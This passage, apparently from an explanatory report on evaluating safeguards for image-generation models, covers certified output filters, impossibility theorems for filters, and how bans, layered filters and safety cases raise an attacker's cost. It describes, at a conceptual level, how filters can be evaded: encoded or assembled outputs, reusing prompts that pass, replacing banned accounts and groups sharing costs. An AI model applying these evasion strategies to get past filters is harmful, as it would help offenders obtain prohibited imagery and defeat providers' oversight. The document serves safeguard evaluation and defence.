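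The procedure is still useful as an additional test. It took 25 minutes on one powerful graphics processor, compared with 40 and 114 minutes for the two attacks that used the model's weights. It also samples systematically around the concept, whereas an attack concentrates on whatever seems to work. An evaluator could therefore run it alongside the attacks and treat the two results as measurements of different adversaries.

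### A bound for an output filter

*Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) certifies a filter instead of an image model. The filter turns a finished image into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of two phrases, one for the prohibited concept and one for an acceptable alternative. From this it computes a confidence g, between 0 and 1, that the image shows the prohibited concept, and it blocks the image if g exceeds a threshold Γ.

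The researchers prove that the filter will still block an image after any change to its embedding x̂ that is no larger than

(1 − τ / (τ + 2|g − Γ|)) × ‖x̂‖,

where ‖x̂‖ is the length of the embedding and τ is a scale factor, normally 100. If the threshold is 0.5 and the filter is completely confident (g = 1), the formula allows a change of 1/101 of the embedding's length, or just under 1%.

This guarantee covers the worst change within the permitted distance, whereas the certificate for erased models covers only an average. But the distance was below 0.15 in the experiments, which is small given that embeddings had an average length of 17 and acceptable and prohibited images were at least 7 apart. Das and colleagues therefore call the bound loose. It is still meaningful, because before they gave the filter extra training, they found changes as small as 0.028 that might have evaded it. They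 also assume an attacker who can alter the embedding directly, which is more power than a customer has.

The guarantee applies only to images that the filter already recognises, so it doesn't cover the 14% of nude images and 20% of violent ones that Espresso missed in tests with ordinary prompts. It also doesn't limit how often the image model produces the concept.

### Theorems about filters on prompts and outputs

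Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* whether a filter outside a language model can always make the model safe. They require the filter to accept nearly all innocent prompts and assume that innocent prompts vary widely.

Their theorems rely on cryptographic assumptions. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes at least a set amount of computation, even with many processors. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies text as a particular model's output.

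| Defence | Assumptions | What the theorem establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter that runs much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | For some model, no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones |
| Any efficient prompt filter | One-way functions exist, and the model shares a secret key with the attacker | The same |
| Any efficient prompt filter | Public-key encryption exists, and the attacker uses the model's public key | The same |
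| Any efficient output filter, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the filter can't consult whatever determines harm | For some model and some standard of harm, no such filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones |
| Filter that rewrites prompts | A watermarking scheme survives the filter's edits | Some model still produces harmful outputs after the rewriting |

The first theorem is the main one because it doesn't require the model to share a key with the attacker. Formally, the model may take about t steps per token, while the filter must take far fewer than tᵋ steps for some fixed ε below 1. The filter's advantage in distinguishing harmful prompts from innocent ones is then at most an inverse power of the security parameter, which is a weaker guarantee than a negligible advantage in the cryptographic sense. The theorem's model also responds to almost all innocent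 prompts exactly as an ordinary model would, so tests with such prompts would probably not reveal the problem.

Each theorem shows that some model defeats every filter of a given kind, but a developer can't use it to predict whether a filter will work on an existing image model. Ball and colleagues concede that their models may be contrived. They reply that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once seemed contrived, as in 2016, when thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason not to dismiss the theorems, but it doesn't show how likely such a weakness is in any given model.

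The requirement that the prompt filter be weaker than the model makes sense for a language model that is expensive to run. A filter with as much computing power could run the model itself and inspect the answer. An image service already runs the model for every accepted request, so the provider can check the picture instead of the prompt. For such a service, the first theorem, about prompt filters, is less important than the one about outputs.

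Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their output theorem concerns cases such as a complex business plan whose consequences nobody can foresee. In the image game, the adversary wins only if the labelling function L detects the concept in the picture. If L is reliable and takes little compute, the provider of a closed model can run it on every picture and block any in which it detects the concept, which reduces the win rate to zero. The output theorem therefore doesn't apply to a concept such as a cat wearing a hat, provided such a function exists.

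Creţu and colleagues expect an accurate labelling function for abuse material to be extremely hard to build, so a provider may not have one. This difficulty comes from ambiguous pictures and imperfect detectors, and measuring it requires experiments rather than cryptography. An imperfect filter can still increase the number of queries an attacker needs, though by less if the attacker learns what kind of image it misses.

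### Disguised and assembled outputs

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a filter can't reliably judge a language model's outputs by their meaning. Their first argument concerns outputs that are computer programs. According to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour, so the problem is called undecidable. A filter that must block every program that behaves like malware would have to solve such a problem. Glukhov and colleagues admit that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce outputs of limited length.

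A second result covers texts of limited length. The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that the user may know how to reverse it, and that the filter has no information about which code they agreed on. It also assumes that an encoded version of a forbidden text is forbidden. Under these assumptions, the filter must permit either every text or none.

An example with ten possible messages, one of them forbidden, shows why. For each of the other nine, there is a code that swaps it with the forbidden message. Any of the nine could be the forbidden message in disguise, so a filter that must never let that message through has to block all ten. The result depends on this demand for certainty. It doesn't show that disguised messages are common, and a security game can permit a small failure rate. Glukhov and colleagues also note that the proof doesn't cover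 a filter that sees the user's instructions as well as the output.

Their third argument is that a user can assemble a forbidden whole from permitted pieces, for example by requesting harmless parts of a harmful program in separate conversations and then combining them. A filter that checks one output at a time never checks the assembled program. Even two permitted outputs are enough, because the user can let one stand for 0 and the other for 1 and obtain any text one binary digit at a time. This requires a model that can encode the text and follow the instructions exactly. The user may also need to know how the pieces fit together. A model that supplies single letters gives no real help to someone who already knows which word to spell.

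### How far these arguments apply to images

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to ordinary images, because there are only finitely many images of a fixed size. If each one has a settled label, a complete table of correct labels exists, although it would be far too large to write down. An evaluator can also generate the image from a particular prompt and noise to check whether they win the game, since a text-to-image model stops after a fixed number of steps. The remaining problems are the number of inputs to check and the images whose label is unsettled.

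The argument about disguised outputs carries over only if the system can follow arbitrary instructions for encoding a picture. A model trained to draw what captions describe has no obvious way to do this. A larger system that can also run code might generate a picture, scramble it, and return a file that the user can unscramble. The security game as written would miss this, because L returns "no" on the scrambled output. The evaluator would have to apply L after the adversary has processed the file.

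Composition carries over more easily. An adversary could ask for a picture of a cat and a picture of a hat, then use editing software to combine them into a cat in a hat. Neither generated image counts as a win, so the measured win rate is zero. This differs from a model combining permitted concepts within one image, which researchers study directly in papers such as *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026).

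An evaluator could extend the game by letting the adversary combine up to k outputs into one final image, then applying L to that image. The baseline should then be what the same person could make with the same software and ordinary photographs. If cats and hats are easy to find elsewhere, the model has contributed little. If the model supplied a piece that the adversary couldn't otherwise obtain, such as a realistic likeness in a particular pose, a filter that checks each output separately has missed that contribution.

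## How much difficulty is enough

One successful adversary refutes a claim of security, but failed adversaries, however many, support it only for the attacks they tried. Creţu and colleagues apply this asymmetry to their own measure, the query count. A count of 12 is enough to show that a defence is inadequate, but they doubt that a high count could show that it is adequate, because nobody knows how much effort would deter offenders.

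### Setting the time limit

The developer chooses the limit, t_max, in the requirement t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max. Creţu and colleagues give 20 years as an example, but they don't derive it from evidence about offenders.

A limit in years also depends on how many machines the attacker has. At a win rate of one in a million, the attacker needs about 3 million queries. At 10 seconds each, these take 347 days on one machine and three and a half days on a hundred. If m machines share the queries, the requirement becomes

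t₁ + t₂ × Q / m ≥ t_max.

For a model to withstand 100 machines for 20 years, the attacker's win rate must be below about 5 in 10 billion, a hundred times lower than for one machine. Machines also get faster. If their speed doubled every two years and the attacker always used the newest, a search that would take 20 years at today's speed would take about six.

The total computing time stays the same however many machines share the work, so a limit in machine-hours or money is more informative than one in years. Three million queries take about 8,300 machine-hours. At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour, the attack costs $8,300 whether it lasts a year or half a week. The 20-year limit is about 175,000 machine-hours, or $175,000. Rental prices change, so the evaluator should state the price used and its date along with the limit.

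### Determined and cooperating offenders

A limit based on an ordinary customer's patience would be far too low. Creţu and colleagues point out that people who seek child sexual abuse material already break the law and use sophisticated means to obtain and distribute it, and are likely to share costs. They may also be willing to wait several days for an image if they think generating one is less risky than obtaining real abuse material.

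Twenty people who split a bill of $8,300 pay about $415 each. They may need only one success, since they can share a working prompt or a fine-tuned model. The evaluator should therefore compare the limit with the cost to a group, counting search and adaptation time only once.

Offenders can also use a different model that has no defence. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), cover only marginal risk, the additional risk that a model introduces, and note that bad actors may already have tools that suit them better. If an existing open model produces the prohibited image in 20 seconds, a 20-year barrier on a new model doesn't make that image harder to get.

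If one developer could use this argument to justify having no defence, every developer could, by pointing to somebody else's unprotected model. The argument also fails if the new model produces something the old one can't, such as a more convincing likeness of a particular child. Marginal risk helps to estimate how much harm a defence prevents, but it is irrelevant to whether the model meets its stated limit, so a report should treat the two questions separately.

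### Bans, monitoring and reports to the authorities

The provider in the game doesn't respond to the adversary, but a real service can. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose text assistant refuses harmful requests and has classifiers to check both requests and answers. The developer also verifies customers' identities, bans those who keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It pays people who report workarounds for the safeguards, and updates its models every 24 hours to block them. It also buys workarounds on black markets when the price falls below what an inexperienced offender might pay.

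Replacing banned accounts can take an attacker longer than running the queries. Suppose an attack needs 1,300 queries and the service bans an account after 20 suspicious ones. At 10 seconds each, the queries take about 3.6 hours, but the attacker needs 65 accounts. Opening them adds more than 32 hours if each takes half an hour, but only about one hour if each takes a minute. The evaluator therefore has to measure how hard it is to open another account rather than assume that a ban ends the attack.

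Testing bans and prompts together is awkward, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues would let the main testers keep their accounts, tell them when the service would have banned them, and add a time penalty. A separate team would measure how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and experts would adjust that time for illegal methods that testers can't use.

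Time doesn't capture everything that deters people. An offender willing to wait a week might stop if the provider could identify them and report them to the police, and the inequality has no term for that fear. Identifying and reporting users also works only when the model is offered as a service, because, as Casper and colleagues note, nobody can centrally monitor what people do with a model they have downloaded.

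### Two defences in series

A service can check requests before generation and pictures afterwards. In this example, the prompt filter lets through 5% of requests for a cat in a hat, and the output filter misses 2% of pictures of one. For simplicity, we assume the model draws a cat in a hat whenever a request for one gets through.

If the two filters fail independently, 5% × 2% = 0.1% of requests succeed, and the attacker needs 2,995 queries. But both filters might fail on the same requests, such as those for an unusual drawing style. If the prompt filter lets through every request whose picture the output filter would miss, 2% of requests succeed, which is 20 times as many, even though each filter's failure rate is unchanged.

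If the prompt filter always gives the same answer to the same prompt, an attacker can also learn which prompts get through and use only those.

| How the filters fail | Attacker draws a new prompt each time | Attacker reuses prompts that pass the first filter |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% of queries win, Q = 2,995 | 2% win, Q = 149 |
| Together | 2% win, Q = 149 | 40% win, Q = 6 |

The same two filters delay the attacker by eight hours or by one minute, depending on their overlap and on what the attacker learns. Multiplying their separate failure rates gives only the most favourable figure in the table. An evaluator should attack the complete system. If a customer could work out which layer blocked each request, the evaluator should let the adversary see this too.

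There is little evidence on which combinations of defences work best. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body, makes no claim about an ideal combination, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, current evaluations focus on safeguards in the model and don't fully cover access controls or monitoring.

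Developers still have a legal reason to use several layers of safeguards. In *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing on the European Union ban on systems that generate abuse material, the law firm Paul, Weiss advises providers of image models to prioritize measures including training-data filtering and classifiers for inputs and outputs. On that advice, a filter that is too weak on its own could still be part of a reasonable set of safeguards. The provider would need to measure how the whole set performs.

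### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must prevent and against which attackers. They should then list the safeguards, gather evidence with outside help, plan regular retests, and decide whether all this justifies the claim that the safeguards meet those requirements. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses what to measure and where to set the threshold for a given level of risk.

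The institute's answer is the work by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom are on its staff. They describe a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Testers first try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they spend evading the safeguards. An "uplift model" then converts that time into expected harm. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the probability that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to spend. Then

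risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates this with the protected assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for an unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

The testers' results determine how far the safeguards shift the success curve. Suppose an offender with an unprotected assistant has a 20% chance of success after making 90 requests over 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds a day per request, the same chance takes 120 days. Suppose also that there are ten attempts a year, that half of the offenders are willing to spend 30 days but only a tenth are willing to spend 120, and that anyone who stops early has no chance. Expected successes then fall from one a year to one every five years.

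The safety case and the security game both measure difficulty as time. In the game, the developer compares one adversary's time with a chosen limit. In the safety case, the developer estimates how many people would spend that long and sets the limit on the resulting harm instead. A limit on harm is easier to justify, but experts have to estimate how many attempts there will be, how long people will persist and how much damage they will do, often with little data. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

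Clymer and colleagues' method suits long projects better than single images. They count only attempts lasting more than two weeks, and allow the developer a month to respond to a new weakness. In their example simulation, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold after someone releases a method that defeats all the safeguards. A prohibited image needs only one successful query, so the harm can occur before the provider notices. They acknowledge that this kind of safety case is difficult to make when a few requests can cause significant harm.

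Their developer is also hypothetical. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reviews what real companies had published about preventing biological misuse. Its author thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, but not a full safety case.

### Whether a small barrier is worth having

The two methods can be combined by using the game's formula for the success curve: p(t) = 1 − (1 − r)^(t/t₂), for an adversary who leaves the model unchanged. In an invented population of 1,000 people who want the prohibited image, 800 would try for five minutes, 150 for an hour and 50 for a week. At 10 seconds an image, the expected numbers who succeed are:

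| Win rate r | Five minutes (800 people) | One hour (150) | One week (50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 800 | 150 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 23% | 800 | 150 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 208 | 146 | 50 | 404 |
| 0.1% | 24 | 45 | 50 | 119 |
| One in a million | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

People who favour modest barriers can point to the rows for 1% and 0.1%. At 1%, the defence stops about 600 people, nearly all of them casual users. A few of them might otherwise have sought worse material or harmed a child they know, so stopping them is worthwhile even if others get through.

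Sceptics can point out that all 50 people who would try for a week still succeed at a win rate of 0.1%, getting about 60 images each, and that they can share those images with everyone who gave up. Creţu and colleagues similarly warn that small barriers may not deter such motivated offenders. A developer could truthfully report "88% fewer successful users" for this population, but a regulator might wrongly conclude that the problem was nearly solved and stop asking for stronger measures.

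The first two rows are close to the win rates that Creţu and colleagues measured without and with their child filter. Cutting the win rate from 78% to 23% stops almost nobody, even among people who would give up after five minutes. The argument for modest barriers is sound in general, but it doesn't justify relying on this filter alone.

A defence has to make success rare enough that some people give up. If it does so with little effect on permitted uses, a developer should adopt it and describe it as a deterrent to casual misuse. The developer needs evidence of a far lower win rate to claim protection against determined offenders. How many people a given rate would stop also depends on how patient they are, and the figures here are made up. Research on how long real offenders persist could therefore change whether a defence is judged adequate as much as a better measurement of r could.

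### What a report should state

Reporting standards for other dangerous capabilities offer a starting point. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up *STREAM*, a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, beginning with chemical and biological tests. They want developers to disclose what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. GovAI recommends reporting how easily people can bypass a model's safeguards, how often harmless prompts trigger them, and how they perform in each version of the service, since a model's protections may differ between platforms.

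A report on a security game needs the following details as well. The example is an invented closed service that filters its outputs.

| Item | What the report might state |
|---|---|
| Game | One query to the complete service, with the output filter on and no fine-tuning. The adversary wins if the picture shows the concept. |
| Baseline | The same adversary wins 62% of queries when the output filter is off. |
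| Adversaries | Ordinary prompts, and two automated searches of 10,000 queries each, with five seeds. None had the weights. |
| Labelling rule | Any cat wearing a hat counts, including drawings. Two of three human raters must agree. |
| Result and interval | The strongest adversary won 6 of 3,000 queries on new images. r is 0.2% (95% interval 0.07% to 0.44%) and Q is about 1,500 (690 to 4,100). |
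| Stand-in | A cat in a hat replaces a prohibited combination of two permitted things. It is more common in the training data, so the win rate may be too high. |
| Cost to permitted uses | Success on prompts for cats without hats fell from 90% to 84%. On unrelated prompts it fell from 90% to 89%. |
| Claim | "A customer using the strongest attack tested needs at least about 690 queries for a 95% chance of success. This takes two hours on one machine, not counting the search for prompts." |

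The claim is modest, but someone can check it and decide whether two hours is enough. It doesn't apply to a version with the output filter switched off.

The report should also give the model version, the test date and the events that would require a new test, such as someone finding a stronger attack or the provider starting to sell fine-tuning. Clymer and colleagues propose keeping testers working for as long as the service runs, and restricting access if the estimated risk becomes too high.
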